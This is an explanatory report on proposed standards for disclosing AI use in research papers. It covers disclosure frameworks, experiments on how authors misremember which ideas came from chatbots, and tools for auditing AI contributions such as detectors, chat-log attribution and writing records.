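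The standard is still a proposal. The first round of consultation ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and opened with Weaver and Seghers's *Preparatory reading on criteria for and approaches to AI disclosure* (2025), which stressed that it was not the policy of the partner organisations. The second round ran from 9 July to 16 October 2026. According to STM's *AI disclosure in research* (2026), a third and final round, on a full draft, was to follow by the end of the year. In May the team planned to publish the standard in December, but *Searching for a common global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* (2026), by SARUA, an association of southern African universities, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the final version.

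### Ideas that never reached the paper

Between the first two rounds, about 100 people took part in a session on thresholds at the World Conference on Research Integrity in Vancouver. The organisers projected proposals and asked attendees to walk to the part of the room that matched their view. One proposal in the slides, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Seghers, Weaver and Perkins, 2026), was that researchers should disclose AI help in generating ideas even if none of the ideas ended up in the manuscript.

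Most attendees seem to have rejected it. Nicola Jones described the scene in a *Science* story about the conference, which a reader quotes in a comment under Jones's post *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines*. Dozens of people walked to the sign for "strongly disagree", a few stood under "strongly agree", and people laughed uncomfortably. The passage gives no exact count, and the result applies only to discarded ideas, so it doesn't show that the same people would let authors leave an AI idea undisclosed if they had adopted it.

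The slides give an argument for each side. One is that discarded ideas have no effect on the finished work, so reporting them is a burden without a benefit. The other is that early exchanges with AI can shape a researcher's thinking indirectly. The organisers had ChatGPT write both arguments and said so on the slides, which is itself a small disclosure of AI help with reasoning.

Experiments with writing assistants give the minority some support, because people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal and so stayed on the assistant's topic. But a rebutted idea does reach the paper, as the view the author argues against, and a rule for adopted ideas could cover it. If a researcher asks for twenty research questions and pursues none of them, readers gain very little from knowing this, and the peer test in the draft would normally let her leave it out.

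Another slide showed a published statement disclosing that a team had used ChatGPT to generate ideas and write the first draft of one section, then rewritten all of it. Attendees had to decide whether this disclosure was necessary. A rule that covers only surviving AI wording would not require it, but the draft standard would if the ideas had substantively influenced the section.

### Staiman's case for leaving ideas out

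Avi Staiman would not ask authors to declare AI help with ideas. He runs a company that helps researchers who write in English as an additional language, and he set out his framework in *Back to Basics*, a February 2026 post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. He thinks publishers should ask whether the work can be trusted and reproduced, not how authors used AI, because asking how produces prompt logs and screenshots that editors don't have the time or expertise to assess.

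In Staiman's framework, the duty to disclose depends on the stage of research. Authors must declare AI used to plan methods, collect or clean data, run statistics or write analysis code. Declaring AI help with finding literature or interpreting results is optional. Authors don't have to declare help with generating research questions, refining hypotheses, drafting, editing or translation. The exemption for writing would suit the authors his company serves, although Hosseini and colleagues reach a similar view on editing. Staiman is not quite consistent about this exemption, since he also suggests that submission forms include a box for language editing.

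He exempts ideas because they do not affect reproducibility, and because responsibility lies in a study's final design and execution. This argument is strong for experiments. Suppose a chatbot suggests that road charges reduce hospital admissions for asthma, and a researcher tests the suggestion against hospital records. Another team can repeat the test without knowing where the idea came from, and the result will depend on the records.

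Authors would also sign a statement taking full responsibility for the data, analyses and interpretations, confirming that AI "did not replace my judgment in analytical decisions", and attesting that the work meets the journal's standards. The writer in version A couldn't honestly sign the second part if choosing the evidence counts as an analytical decision, even though the framework doesn't require her to declare that the chatbot chose it. She could sign if "analytical" means only statistics. Staiman intended to make things simpler for authors, but a writer in her position who reads the statement strictly couldn't submit her paper honestly.

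### Intentional and substantial use

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini proposed a test between these two positions in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* (2025). They would make disclosure mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. A use is intentional if the researcher employs AI directly with a specific goal in mind. It is substantial if it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports or elaborates on a study's conclusions, or if it directly affects the content. They give three criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough:

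- using AI to make decisions that directly affect the results;
- using AI to generate content, data or images;
- using AI to analyse content, data or images.

Version B meets the second criterion. Version A also seems to require disclosure, since the writer deliberately asked for help and the chatbot chose the evidence that supports her conclusion. If the chatbot had supplied only the thesis, the criteria would be harder to apply. A thesis directly affects an article's content, but the criteria mention decisions, content and analysis, not ideas.

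The intention requirement excuses researchers from disclosing influence they did not seek. If the road-charge writer types a question into a search engine and an AI summary above the results gives her the thesis, she has arguably not used AI intentionally. This seems fair, because people can hardly report what they did not notice, but it also excludes some of the influence readers might most want to know about. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that AI in search engines, word processors and laboratory equipment can significantly affect the work of people who do not use it deliberately, but still limit the duty to disclose to substantial and deliberate uses. The draft global standard has no intention requirement, so an author who remembers where the thesis came from would have to disclose the summary.

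Hosseini and colleagues want disclosure to be voluntary for editing help but not for new text written by a model, because the model draws on earlier publications and can hide where ideas came from. This concern applies at least as strongly to version A, which their paper on writing help does not discuss, as to version B, where the writer brought the ideas herself.

| Proposal | Version A: AI's argument, her words | Version B: her argument, AI's words |
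|---|---|---|
| Weaver and colleagues, draft standard | Disclose | Probably disclose |
| Staiman, declarations by stage | Nothing for the thesis, optional for the literature | Nothing to declare |
| Resnik and Hosseini, intentional and substantial use | Disclose | Disclose |
| Hosseini and colleagues, voluntary for editing help | Not covered | Not covered by the voluntary rule |

Staiman's framework treats the two versions almost alike, as the video platforms do, but it is based on threats to reproducibility rather than the presence of synthetic pictures and sound.

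### Books and colleagues give ideas too

Researchers have long taken ideas from books, seminars and search engines, and someone in Vancouver asked why AI should be singled out. One reply is that researchers already have to credit many of these sources. If the road-charge writer took her thesis from a book, she would cite it, and if a colleague suggested it over lunch, she would probably thank him in the acknowledgements. In a post on The Scholarly Kitchen, Weaver, Seghers and colleagues argue that researchers should be as transparent about AI as about any other contribution to their work. On this view, thanking the colleague but not mentioning a chatbot that gave the same help would be singling AI out.

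The comparison with colleagues also limits how much a journal can reasonably ask for. Earp and colleagues oppose making authors hand over every prompt and reply from ordinary writing help, partly because human collaboration has no clear equivalent. They also worry that scholars who expect strangers to read their prompts will censor themselves while exploring an idea. These objections do not apply to a short notice, and some journals have short ways to disclose AI help with ideas. AAFP's *AI Best Practices*, guidance for authors in family medicine, offers a sentence for authors who used AI to "brainstorm research questions, hypotheses, or conceptual frameworks". The journal Hypothesis has a form with a row for the research idea, where authors enter the tool and the initials of whoever used it.

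A chatbot is also a worse source than a book in that a reader cannot trace its ideas back to an author. Earp and colleagues describe a "provenance problem", in which a model puts someone else's idea into a manuscript without credit and the researcher does not notice, or even comes to believe the idea was hers. Suppose the chatbot suggests spending the road-charge revenue on free bus passes for night workers, and an economist proposed the same thing in an obscure paper years ago. A reviewer who read that the idea came from a chatbot would know that nobody may have looked for the original, but the economist would still get no credit. A conscientious author would search for the original before submitting.

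Another reply is that a colleague's suggestion reaches a handful of people, while millions share the same few chatbots and may get the same thesis. A disclosure in one paper can't show this, but a funder or publisher could count disclosures across thousands of papers if authors used standard headings that software can read, as the drafting team proposed in its first round. Search engines also show millions of people the same first page of results, which weakens this reason to single out AI. But they mostly lead to documents with named authors, which readers can judge for themselves.

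### How clear is "substantive"?

Anyone applying the draft's threshold will ask what "substantive" means. The 18 editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* all agreed that authors must disclose substantial use, but they defined it differently, and one called the distinction "a very gray line". In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what they should disclose, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026). Staiman blames vague and demanding rules for much of the current failure to disclose AI use.

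One editor raised the case of authors who use AI as a mock peer reviewer, which the word does not settle. Suppose the road-charge writer shows a chatbot her finished argument and asks for the strongest objection. It replies that delivery firms will pass the charge on to their customers, and she adds a section to answer this. The thesis and evidence are still hers, but the article now has a section that would not otherwise exist. Sensible readers could disagree about whether they needed to know about the chatbot's help.

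Under the draft, researchers would decide what to disclose by asking what a peer would need to know, rather than how much the AI did. Authors already judge what readers need when they write methods sections. The answer can also vary by field. In Vancouver, the organisers asked whether a chemical engineer should disclose that AI had polished a manuscript, then asked the same about a philosopher. Weaver and colleagues accept that such editing may be substantive in philosophy and routine elsewhere, and suggest that fields develop their own sub-categories. Authorship rules already use a similar term, requiring a substantial contribution, and journals manage to apply it despite frequent disputes.

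A vague word causes much more trouble when authors can be penalized for misreading it. The drafting team wants to encourage reflection, so an author who discloses when unsure loses little under its standard. A journal or funder that rejects papers or opens misconduct cases would be safer using a list of specific acts, such as asking AI to propose a hypothesis. A list will miss some kinds of influence, but an author can tell whether she has done the things on it.

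### When readers cannot redo the reasoning

The remaining objection to disclosing this help is that authors are responsible for their paper regardless of who had the idea. Adya Misra, quoted in the same *Science* story, wants to know only that AI was used and that the authors take responsibility, and thinks the rest "seems like a waste of time". Staiman's signed statement is based on much the same view.

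His reason for exempting ideas, that they don't affect reproducibility, is much weaker when a paper has no experiment to repeat. A reader of the road-charge article can look up each study it cites, but to redo the reasoning she would have to search the literature herself, find the studies the article leaves out and decide which objections deserve an answer. Most readers will never do this and rely on the author to have done it. If a chatbot did it instead, they have lost the main reason to trust the selection, and they won't learn that from a statement that the author takes responsibility.

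The origin of a hypothesis can matter even in an experiment. If a chatbot suggests a hypothesis to fit data it has already seen, and the researcher then "tests" it on the same data, another team could reproduce every number without learning that the test wasn't a real one. Scientists knew about this problem long before chatbots. It shows that the idea and analysis stages, which Staiman treats separately, can overlap, and that readers sometimes need to know when a hypothesis was formed and what it was based on.

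At a second session in Vancouver, Weaver, Perkins and Seghers presented *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, which describes a gap between "I take responsibility" and "I can verify what it did". Their slides suggest that journals ask which step the researcher delegated, and list what a person should then check. If AI proposed the hypothesis, the person should be able to explain why the question matters. If AI drafted the interpretation, the person should look at context, uncertainty and counterexamples. For the writer in version A, looking for counterexamples means searching for studies that point the other way. If she did that, saying so would reassure readers more than a general promise, and if she did not, she would have a reason to do it before submitting.

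Hosseini and colleagues raise a practical objection to any compulsory rule: it achieves transparency only if someone can enforce it. They were discussing AI text, and an AI's idea is even harder to trace when the author puts it in their own words. Resnik and colleagues, who include Hosseini, are less concerned about enforcement in the case of ghost authorship, because they regard authorship requirements as ethical ideals, not legally enforceable rules. The two positions are compatible if an unenforceable rule is justified for large contributions to the substance but not for trivial help with style. By that standard, disclosure is more warranted for the thesis and evidence in version A than for a polished paragraph.

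Even honest authors would have to remember how AI influenced their work. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in *PLOS Biology* on 3 December, Trattner (2026) objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record while they work, so that others can check those choices. The road-charge writer could note on the day that the chatbot suggested focusing on poorer districts and that she agreed after reading two of its four studies. This would take her a minute. Without the note, she might remember the focus as her own idea six months later. In the Oxford survey, only 36% of researchers said they recorded their use of AI.

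## Can authors tell which ideas came from AI?

Most researchers keep no record of how they use AI, so when a journal asks which ideas came from a chatbot, they have to answer from memory. People can remember an idea well and still be wrong about who thought of it. Psychologists documented this error long before chatbots existed, and recent experiments have found it in people who work with AI.

### Why people forget where a thought came from

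*Source memory* is the ability to remember where, when and how one got information, as opposed to recognising the information itself. According to the leading theory, people work out the source from details that come back with the memory, such as a voice, a place, a feeling or the effort of solving a problem. When there are few such details, people rely on cruder cues, such as how familiar the thought seems or how easily it comes to mind.

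The US Office of Research Integrity describes how a researcher named Gilchrist credited John Robinson, a plumber in the town where Gilchrist spent his summers, with helping to develop part of a theory of how people perceive lightness. A holiday conversation with a plumber is easy to remember because it comes with plenty of detail. A chatbot's suggestions may be harder to remember as someone else's ideas, because they appear in the same window and style every day and the writer often reworks them as she reads.

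People are especially bad at remembering which source something came from when two sources produce similar material. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out material from the experimenter, and later misattributed much of it. Readers can also confuse sources. In *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), 101 people tested online recalled poorly which content came from AI and which from a person.

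People are more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own after working on it. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), students in groups of four took turns suggesting new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student then wrote down improvements to some of the group's ideas, pictured others and left the rest alone. A week later the students tried to list their own ideas, with instructions not to guess. Out of every 12 ideas from other people, the average student claimed about 1.4 as their own after improving them, compared with 0.5 after picturing them and 0.3 after leaving them alone.

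Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea takes much the same mental work as having it, so people later mistake one memory for the other. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, found the same pattern even when they offered people money to avoid claiming others' ideas. The road-charge writer in version A is in much the same position as these students, because she takes a thesis from the chatbot and then spends weeks improving it.

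### The AI Memory Gap experiment

Zindulka and colleagues recruited 184 people in Britain and the United States and gave each eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of one to three keywords. They thought of the ideas themselves for half of the problems and copied them from a chatbot for the other half. They then entered a sentence explaining each idea, which they either wrote themselves or copied from the chatbot, so the study covered all four combinations of human and AI ideas and sentences.

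About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said whether they remembered working on each one. For those they remembered, they said whether the idea and the sentence had each been their own or had come with AI support, and rated how sure they were.

The table shows how often they were right, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Who supplied what | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
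|---|---|---|
| Person supplied both | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot's idea, person's sentence (like version A) | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person's idea, chatbot's sentence (like version B) | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot supplied both | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues also report the results as odds, which can sound more drastic. Odds here are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Someone who is right nine times out of ten has odds of 9 to 1, and someone who is right five times out of ten has odds of 1 to 1. Going from the first to the second cuts the odds by 89%, although the share of correct answers only falls from 90% to 50%.

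In the experiment, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were about 12 to 1 when participants had used no AI. When they had written up a chatbot's idea themselves, the odds were about 0.6 to 1, a fall of 95%. They were therefore wrong about 62% of the time, not 95%. When the chatbot had written up a participant's own idea, the odds fell by 86% compared with using no AI.

Participants were least accurate in the equivalent of version A, the case that an influence trigger is meant to catch. If asked under such a rule where each idea came from, they would have claimed most of the chatbot's ideas as their own, without intending to deceive. A surface trigger would have been easier for them to follow, because in the equivalent of version B, where the wording must be disclosed, they correctly said they had used AI for the sentence 80% of the time.

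Participants in Version B made the opposite error, crediting the chatbot with 36% of the ideas they had come up with themselves and had the chatbot write up. An author who made this mistake on a disclosure form would lose credit she deserved.

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, so the researchers fitted a second model in which a participant who recognises an item either remembers its source or guesses. They estimate that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When participants had to guess, they chose AI 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. People who had forgotten the source therefore tended to claim the idea and credit the chatbot with the wording. Authors who guessed this way on a disclosure form would report too much AI help with writing and too little with thinking.

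The test may have contributed to the gap between ideas and sentences, because participants saw only the sentences. Most (58%) said they had looked for clues in the writing, such as tone, grammar or length. Such clues help identify who wrote a sentence, but in version A they point to the wrong source for the idea, since the phrasing is the writer's own. An author filling in a form has much the same problem if she has only her finished article to go on.

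Participants were also overconfident. On average, they overestimated how well they had done by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. When they had written up the chatbot's ideas themselves, their confidence about where the ideas came from barely predicted whether they were right. It averaged 80 out of 100, only five points lower than when they had used no AI. An editor will therefore learn very little from an author's certainty that an idea was their own.

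### How far the result carries over to real work

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in some respects. Participants produced 40 small ideas in about 75 minutes, switching throughout between using the chatbot and thinking for themselves. They had no particular reason to care about the ideas, and fewer than one in ten guessed that the second session would test their memory. A researcher who spends a year on a thesis will probably remember more about how she arrived at it. She may also have notes and saved chats, which the participants lacked.

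In other respects the test was easier than real life. A paper can take months or years to write, and Perfect and Stark report that people falsely claim more of the ideas they have improved after a longer delay. In one of their earlier studies, people who improved ideas twice claimed up to 13 times as many of them. Authors revise their ideas far more than twice.

Studies of other kinds of AI use also suggest that people misjudge how they use it. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what people said about their chatbot use with the chat histories they donated, and found that only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. They were especially likely to underestimate how often they asked for answers to subjective personal questions. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI on 33% of the tasks in an experiment but used it on 47%. For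 easy tasks, they predicted 20% but used it on 38%. The draft global standard calls for authors to add up small uses like these. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own AI conversations, the participants' views of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale.

There is some evidence, however, that people's sense of authorship is related to what they contributed. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write a short argumentative essay with a chatbot while software recorded the exchange. People whose confidence in their own ability stayed steady contributed more of the final text, by the researchers' measure, and felt more like its author. But they gave their ratings straight after finishing, and the questions were about the essay as a whole, not where each idea came from.

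### People who know and sign anyway

Some people leave AI out of the credits even though they know what it did. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people produced postcards about a trip to New York, mostly with text from GPT-3, and published them on a blog. Participants tended to say that the AI's texts belonged to the AI, but most put only their own names on them. Whichever way they used AI, no more than seven of the 30 mentioned it in the author field. One called AI "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say".

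In a second study, Draxler and colleagues replaced the blank author field with a list that included "AI". This time 71 of 96 people, or about 74%, credited AI. The studies differed in other ways, so the list may not account for the whole increase, but it probably reminded people that they could name AI. Participants still credited a fictional human ghostwriter called Sasha more often, in 82% of cases.

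An author who forgets that an idea came from AI and one who hides it make the same false declaration, and a reader can't tell which happened. If a journal finds an old chat in which a chatbot proposed an author's hypothesis, the chat shows that her declaration was wrong, but not that she lied. A rule that treats every omission as misconduct would therefore punish some people for forgetting, most often in version A.

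### Forms that help authors write a disclosure

Authors may also leave things out because they don't know what to include. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* suggests that writers describe their AI use by how replaceable the AI was, how much effort they put in, how intentional the use was and how much AI output they included. It also proposes that platforms partly automate the writing of statements. Xexéo discusses the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework, which gives authors a standard statement with headings such as conceptualisation, data analysis and interpretation.

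DAISY, an online form for writing AI disclosure statements, is one of the few such aids that researchers have tested. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox designed it after reviewing 11 publishers' policies and holding sessions with 11 academics (*AI Disclosure with DAISY*, 2026). Authors rate AI's help as none, low, medium or high for each of six activities, including ideation and brainstorming. They can add details of the tools they used and how they checked the output. The form then generates a statement they can edit.

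To evaluate the form, the researchers asked 31 academics to write a disclosure statement for a paper they had worked on, first unaided and then with DAISY. They scored each statement on whether it included six elements that publishers ask for: the tool, its version, where the authors used it, for what purpose, how much, and an acceptance of responsibility. The average score rose from 1.90 without the form to 4.42 with it. Statements improved most in reporting where and how much authors had used AI and who was responsible. Authors were no less comfortable with the longer statements, and 15 of the 31 preferred the generated version after they had edited it.

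The form also prompted authors to disclose uses they had omitted. One author, writing unaided, disclosed that ChatGPT had helped with "grammar edits". Using DAISY, the same author added that AI had drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables. Another had assumed that no disclosure was necessary until the questions reminded them of translation tools.

These results show that the statements were more complete, but not that they were more accurate, because the researchers did not compare them with records of what the authors had done. The scores also rose partly because the form asks for the elements that the researchers counted. All the authors wrote their unaided statement first, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the task.

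DAISY also relies on authors' memories. A heading for ideation can remind the road-charge writer that she asked a chatbot for ideas. If she now believes that the thesis was hers, she will choose "none" and the form will produce a well-written sentence that repeats her mistake. Several participants said they would rather have their usual chatbot write the statement, which could make the problem worse. Ahmetoglu and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no independent knowledge of how the authors did the research, so it may write a plausible account that misrepresents how much help they had.

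### Writing it down at the time

The simplest remedy is to record AI's help as it happens. In a University of Bayreuth press release, Zindulka says it is unrealistic to expect students to disclose the details of AI use from memory, and recommends documenting the work from the outset. Trattner proposes a decision record for researchers that would do this. A journal could encourage the practice by posting its disclosure questions on its website, so that authors can read them long before they submit.

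Zindulka and colleagues suggest that software could give AI output distinct colours or animations, or put idea generation in a separate view from editing, so that writers have more details to help them recall an idea's source. They also advise people who must rely on memory either to do both the thinking and the writing themselves or to use AI for both. Participants who used AI for both were right about an idea's source 79% of the time, compared with 38% when they wrote up its ideas themselves. The writer in version A, though, would then have to let the chatbot write the article as well, which is a lot to give up for a more accurate form.

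Journals could also ask authors only whether AI suggested any of their ideas. Nearly everyone in the experiment could presumably have answered this correctly, even though they often couldn't say which ideas came from a chatbot. The answer is therefore more likely to be true than a list of AI-suggested ideas, but it doesn't tell readers whether AI suggested the paper's thesis.

A note made while using a chatbot records only the influence that the writer notices. If a question from the chatbot about night workers changes the direction of her article without her realising it, she won't write it down. A saved chat would still contain the question, but she would have to reread the conversation and recognise how the question had changed her article.

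## Can anyone else check where an idea came from?

An editor could also read an author's saved chats to *audit* a disclosure, which means that someone other than the author checks whether it is true and complete. An auditor can examine the finished item or the records of how the author made it. Most checks start with the finished item because it is much easier to get.

### Text detectors, watermarks and signed files

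An AI text detector estimates from the wording of a passage whether a model wrote it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists vendors' advertised accuracy, including 99.98% for Pangram on AI-generated text and 99.39% for GPTZero. Researchers find that the best detectors rarely mistake human writing for AI text, but their results differ widely on how much AI text the detectors miss.

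Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. The team, which includes a Pangram employee, found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model, also caught 97% and flagged one human text when the researchers asked it who wrote each text.

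*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 23 models reduced scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT to their key points and wrote new abstracts from those points, much as the chatbot does in version B. Pangram 3.3.2, an earlier release, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model. Pangram has since retired that release, and the current one may do better. But detection can fail in the same way whenever a new model appears. Detectors that the researchers trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer.

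Text that mixes human and AI writing is also hard to check. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram both produce few false positives with their "AI" label, but many more if a "mixed" label also counts as AI use. The study could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because only the applicants knew how they had written them.

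To watermark text, the provider's system tilts the model's choice between words according to a secret pattern, and software that has the pattern can find it later. Watermarking is one way for providers to meet their legal duty in the EU to mark AI output. C2PA, the standard for signed file metadata, can preserve a verifiable history of how someone created and edited a file (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026, *Who Shaped What?*). A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and whether anyone has changed it since.

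All three methods depend on the words or the file, so they can't detect AI's influence in version A, where the words are the writer's own. A detector could correctly label her prose human, and a C2PA record could correctly show that she typed the file, but neither would be evidence that the argument was hers.

### Detectors that look for AI ideas

Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to detect AI-generated ideas independently of the prose. Another AI model first reduces a document to an outline of its content, and IdeaLens classifies the outline. The researchers trained it on a million such outlines, paraphrased to remove the original wording. To test a case like version A, they had 17 computer science students and academics write 50 stories in their own words from AI-generated outlines. IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 stories, while Pangram 4 flagged four.

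Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose models on the same task, using those 50 stories and documents in which AI had written or polished a person's ideas. The table shows how often each tool correctly identified the source of the ideas.

| Tool | AI's ideas, human words (like version A) | Human ideas, AI's words (like version B) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 97% |
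| IdeaLens | 68% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% | 98% |

A tool can sometimes recognise an AI idea that a person has reworded, but only by its resemblance to typical AI ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues found that IdeaLens scores ideas as more AI-like when their details could apply to almost any similar subject, when their claims go beyond the evidence and when they leave out downsides. It may therefore mistake a person's general argument for a chatbot's, or miss a chatbot's thesis that a writer has filled with facts about her own city. Most of the 16 stories that IdeaLens missed had fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally followed the outline while adding events or details of their own.

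A test of where ideas came from can also end up relying on wording. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell whether a person or an AI had contributed each criticism in a set of peer reviews. The models reached an F1 score of about 90%, a measure that combines how many of a tool's flags are right with how many cases it finds. The score fell to about 60% after the researchers rewrote the AI-written sentences to remove stylistic cues. IdeaLens avoids much of this problem by reading outlines. However, its 50 test writers each followed a complete AI plan for a short story, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a policy article in which only the thesis came from a chatbot.

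IdeaLens also gave a 98.3% probability that AI had supplied the ideas in Stanley Druckenmiller's *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, well above its cut-off of 86.3%. The op-ed's editor defended it as the investor's own argument. Rajendhran and colleagues say that the score is not direct evidence of how he worked, and that nobody should treat a verdict as conclusive by itself. Their other tests suggest how the editor and the detector could both be right. IdeaLens flagged about 95% of the texts that AI wrote from a topic alone, but 7% of those it wrote from a full human outline. Druckenmiller may have given a chatbot his opinion in a sentence and let it find the supporting points. The score is a good reason to ask for his chat logs, which would show whether he did.

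### How CoTrace reads a chat log

If an auditor does get the logs, someone has to work out from them who contributed what. CoTrace, the method that Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, automates this. It uses AI models as judges and has four steps:

1. The judge divides the conversation into single actions, such as asking a question or proposing a plan. It identifies the goals that the conversation is working towards, and labels each action as shaping a goal, executing it or neither.
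2. It splits each goal into requirements, which are conditions that the result either meets or fails, such as "the itinerary includes a rest stop after lunch".
3. It decides which earlier actions influenced each requirement. Direct influence, such as stating the requirement, scores 4 or 5. Indirect influence, such as asking the question that prompted it, scores 1 to 3.
4. It adds up the scores for each participant.

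The sum in the last step is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

Here *p* is the participant, *ρ* is the role (shaping or executing), *r* is the requirement and I(a → r) is the influence score of an action *a* on that requirement. The sum covers every action the participant took in that role. Adding the results for all the requirements of a goal gives each participant's contribution to that goal.

Take a short invented log for version A. The writer asks for a good angle for an article on traffic. The chatbot proposes arguing that the city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and lists four studies to cite. She agrees to both and says that the article must stay under 900 words. The chatbot asks whether the charge would hurt people on night shifts, and she replies that the article must have a section about them. Suppose the judge treats the first two requirements as the chatbot's. The shaping scores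 might then be:

| Requirement | Writer | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the charge | 2 (she asked for an angle) | 5 |
| Cite the four studies | 0 | 5 |
| Stay under 900 words | 5 | 0 |
| Include a section on night workers | 5 | 3 (it asked the question) |
| Total | 12 | 13 |

The chatbot gets 13 of the 25 points, or 52%. It picked the thesis and all the evidence, but the writer scores almost as high because the formula gives a word limit as much weight as the thesis. If she added ten more instructions about headings, spelling and layout, each worth 5 points, the chatbot's share would fall to 17% with no change to the argument. A writer who knew how the score worked could lower it this way on purpose.

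CoTrace could also miss the thesis. Its judge is instructed not to count advice, and to count a requirement only if it is stated or adopted as binding in the conversation. If the writer reads the chatbot's proposal, closes the window and starts writing, the log won't show that the writer adopted the thesis.

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, the AI models accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping. They contributed more to the details. In ordinary chats, they introduced about a third of the requirements in writing tasks and nearly half in data analysis. The conversations involved models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may contribute a different share. The overall figure is also hard to interpret because, as the example of the ten formatting instructions shows, an AI with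 a low share may still have supplied the main idea.

### How far to trust the judge

One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations by hand and agreed with the judge on 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. Agreement was high, but the only checker belonged to the team that built the tool, so the test was not independent. In six of the nine wrong influence labels, the judge credited the wrong party. In some of these cases, the user had stated a broad aim and the model had worked out the specific requirement, but the judge credited the user. An auditor of version A would most want to avoid this mistake.

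Kim and colleagues also randomly corrupted up to 30% of the judge's labels and found that their main conclusions mostly held. This is reassuring about averages over hundreds of conversations, but an author under audit has only one or a few. If the judge credits the thesis to the wrong party, errors in other people's logs won't cancel out that mistake.

The result also depends on which model is the judge. Kim and colleagues measured how far the requirements that GPT-5.2 extracted rested on the same actions in the log as those extracted by other models. The average overlap was 70% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 28% with a small Llama model. A university and a student could run different judges on the same conversation and get different lists of what was decided in it.

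The ten people who read CoTrace's analysis of their own trip-planning chats rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5 on average, and nine said it showed them something they hadn't noticed. But one participant, who had used the AI's suggestions as a starting point and then chosen among them, objected that the tool gave no credit for thinking. Those choices had left little trace in the chat.

### Records made while writing

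A chat log records only the conversation with the AI, but *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes several tools that record the writing itself. Grammarly Authorship separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports, and can replay the writing. Humanly records a session, including any AI help within its own platform, and packages the record as a certificate. DraftMarks shows readers how a text changed and where individual phrases came from.

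These records are good evidence in version B, where a pasted paragraph shows up as pasted. In version A the writer types every word, so the record would show an article typed by a person. The replay would also look natural, because she paused, deleted and rephrased as she worked out how to express the chatbot's argument.

Xiao's own tool, Reactant, keeps a closer record of what the AI did. An author writes instructions to an AI agent inside the document, and the software stores each instruction with the text before and after the change. If the changes the agent reports match the stored texts, Reactant labels them "verified". Xiao says this means the changes are consistent with the record, and does not prove that the agent correctly reported which phrase replaced which. Changes made outside the tool appear as an interval with no instruction attached. An auditor could see that the text had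 changed, but not whether the author had worked out the change alone or pasted it from another chatbot.

Some organisations already build AI records into their work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) sets out guidance from Idaho National Laboratory for software that has to meet nuclear-industry quality standards. Developers attach a note on AI's role to each change and store a readable log of the AI session alongside the code. Automatic checks block submissions that lack the required records, and a human who did not write the code must review it. The team tried the guidance on two simulations that they could compare with published experiments, so reviewers can test whether the code is right as well as read how it was written. The road-charge article has no such reference result, so readers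 would have to rely more on its log.

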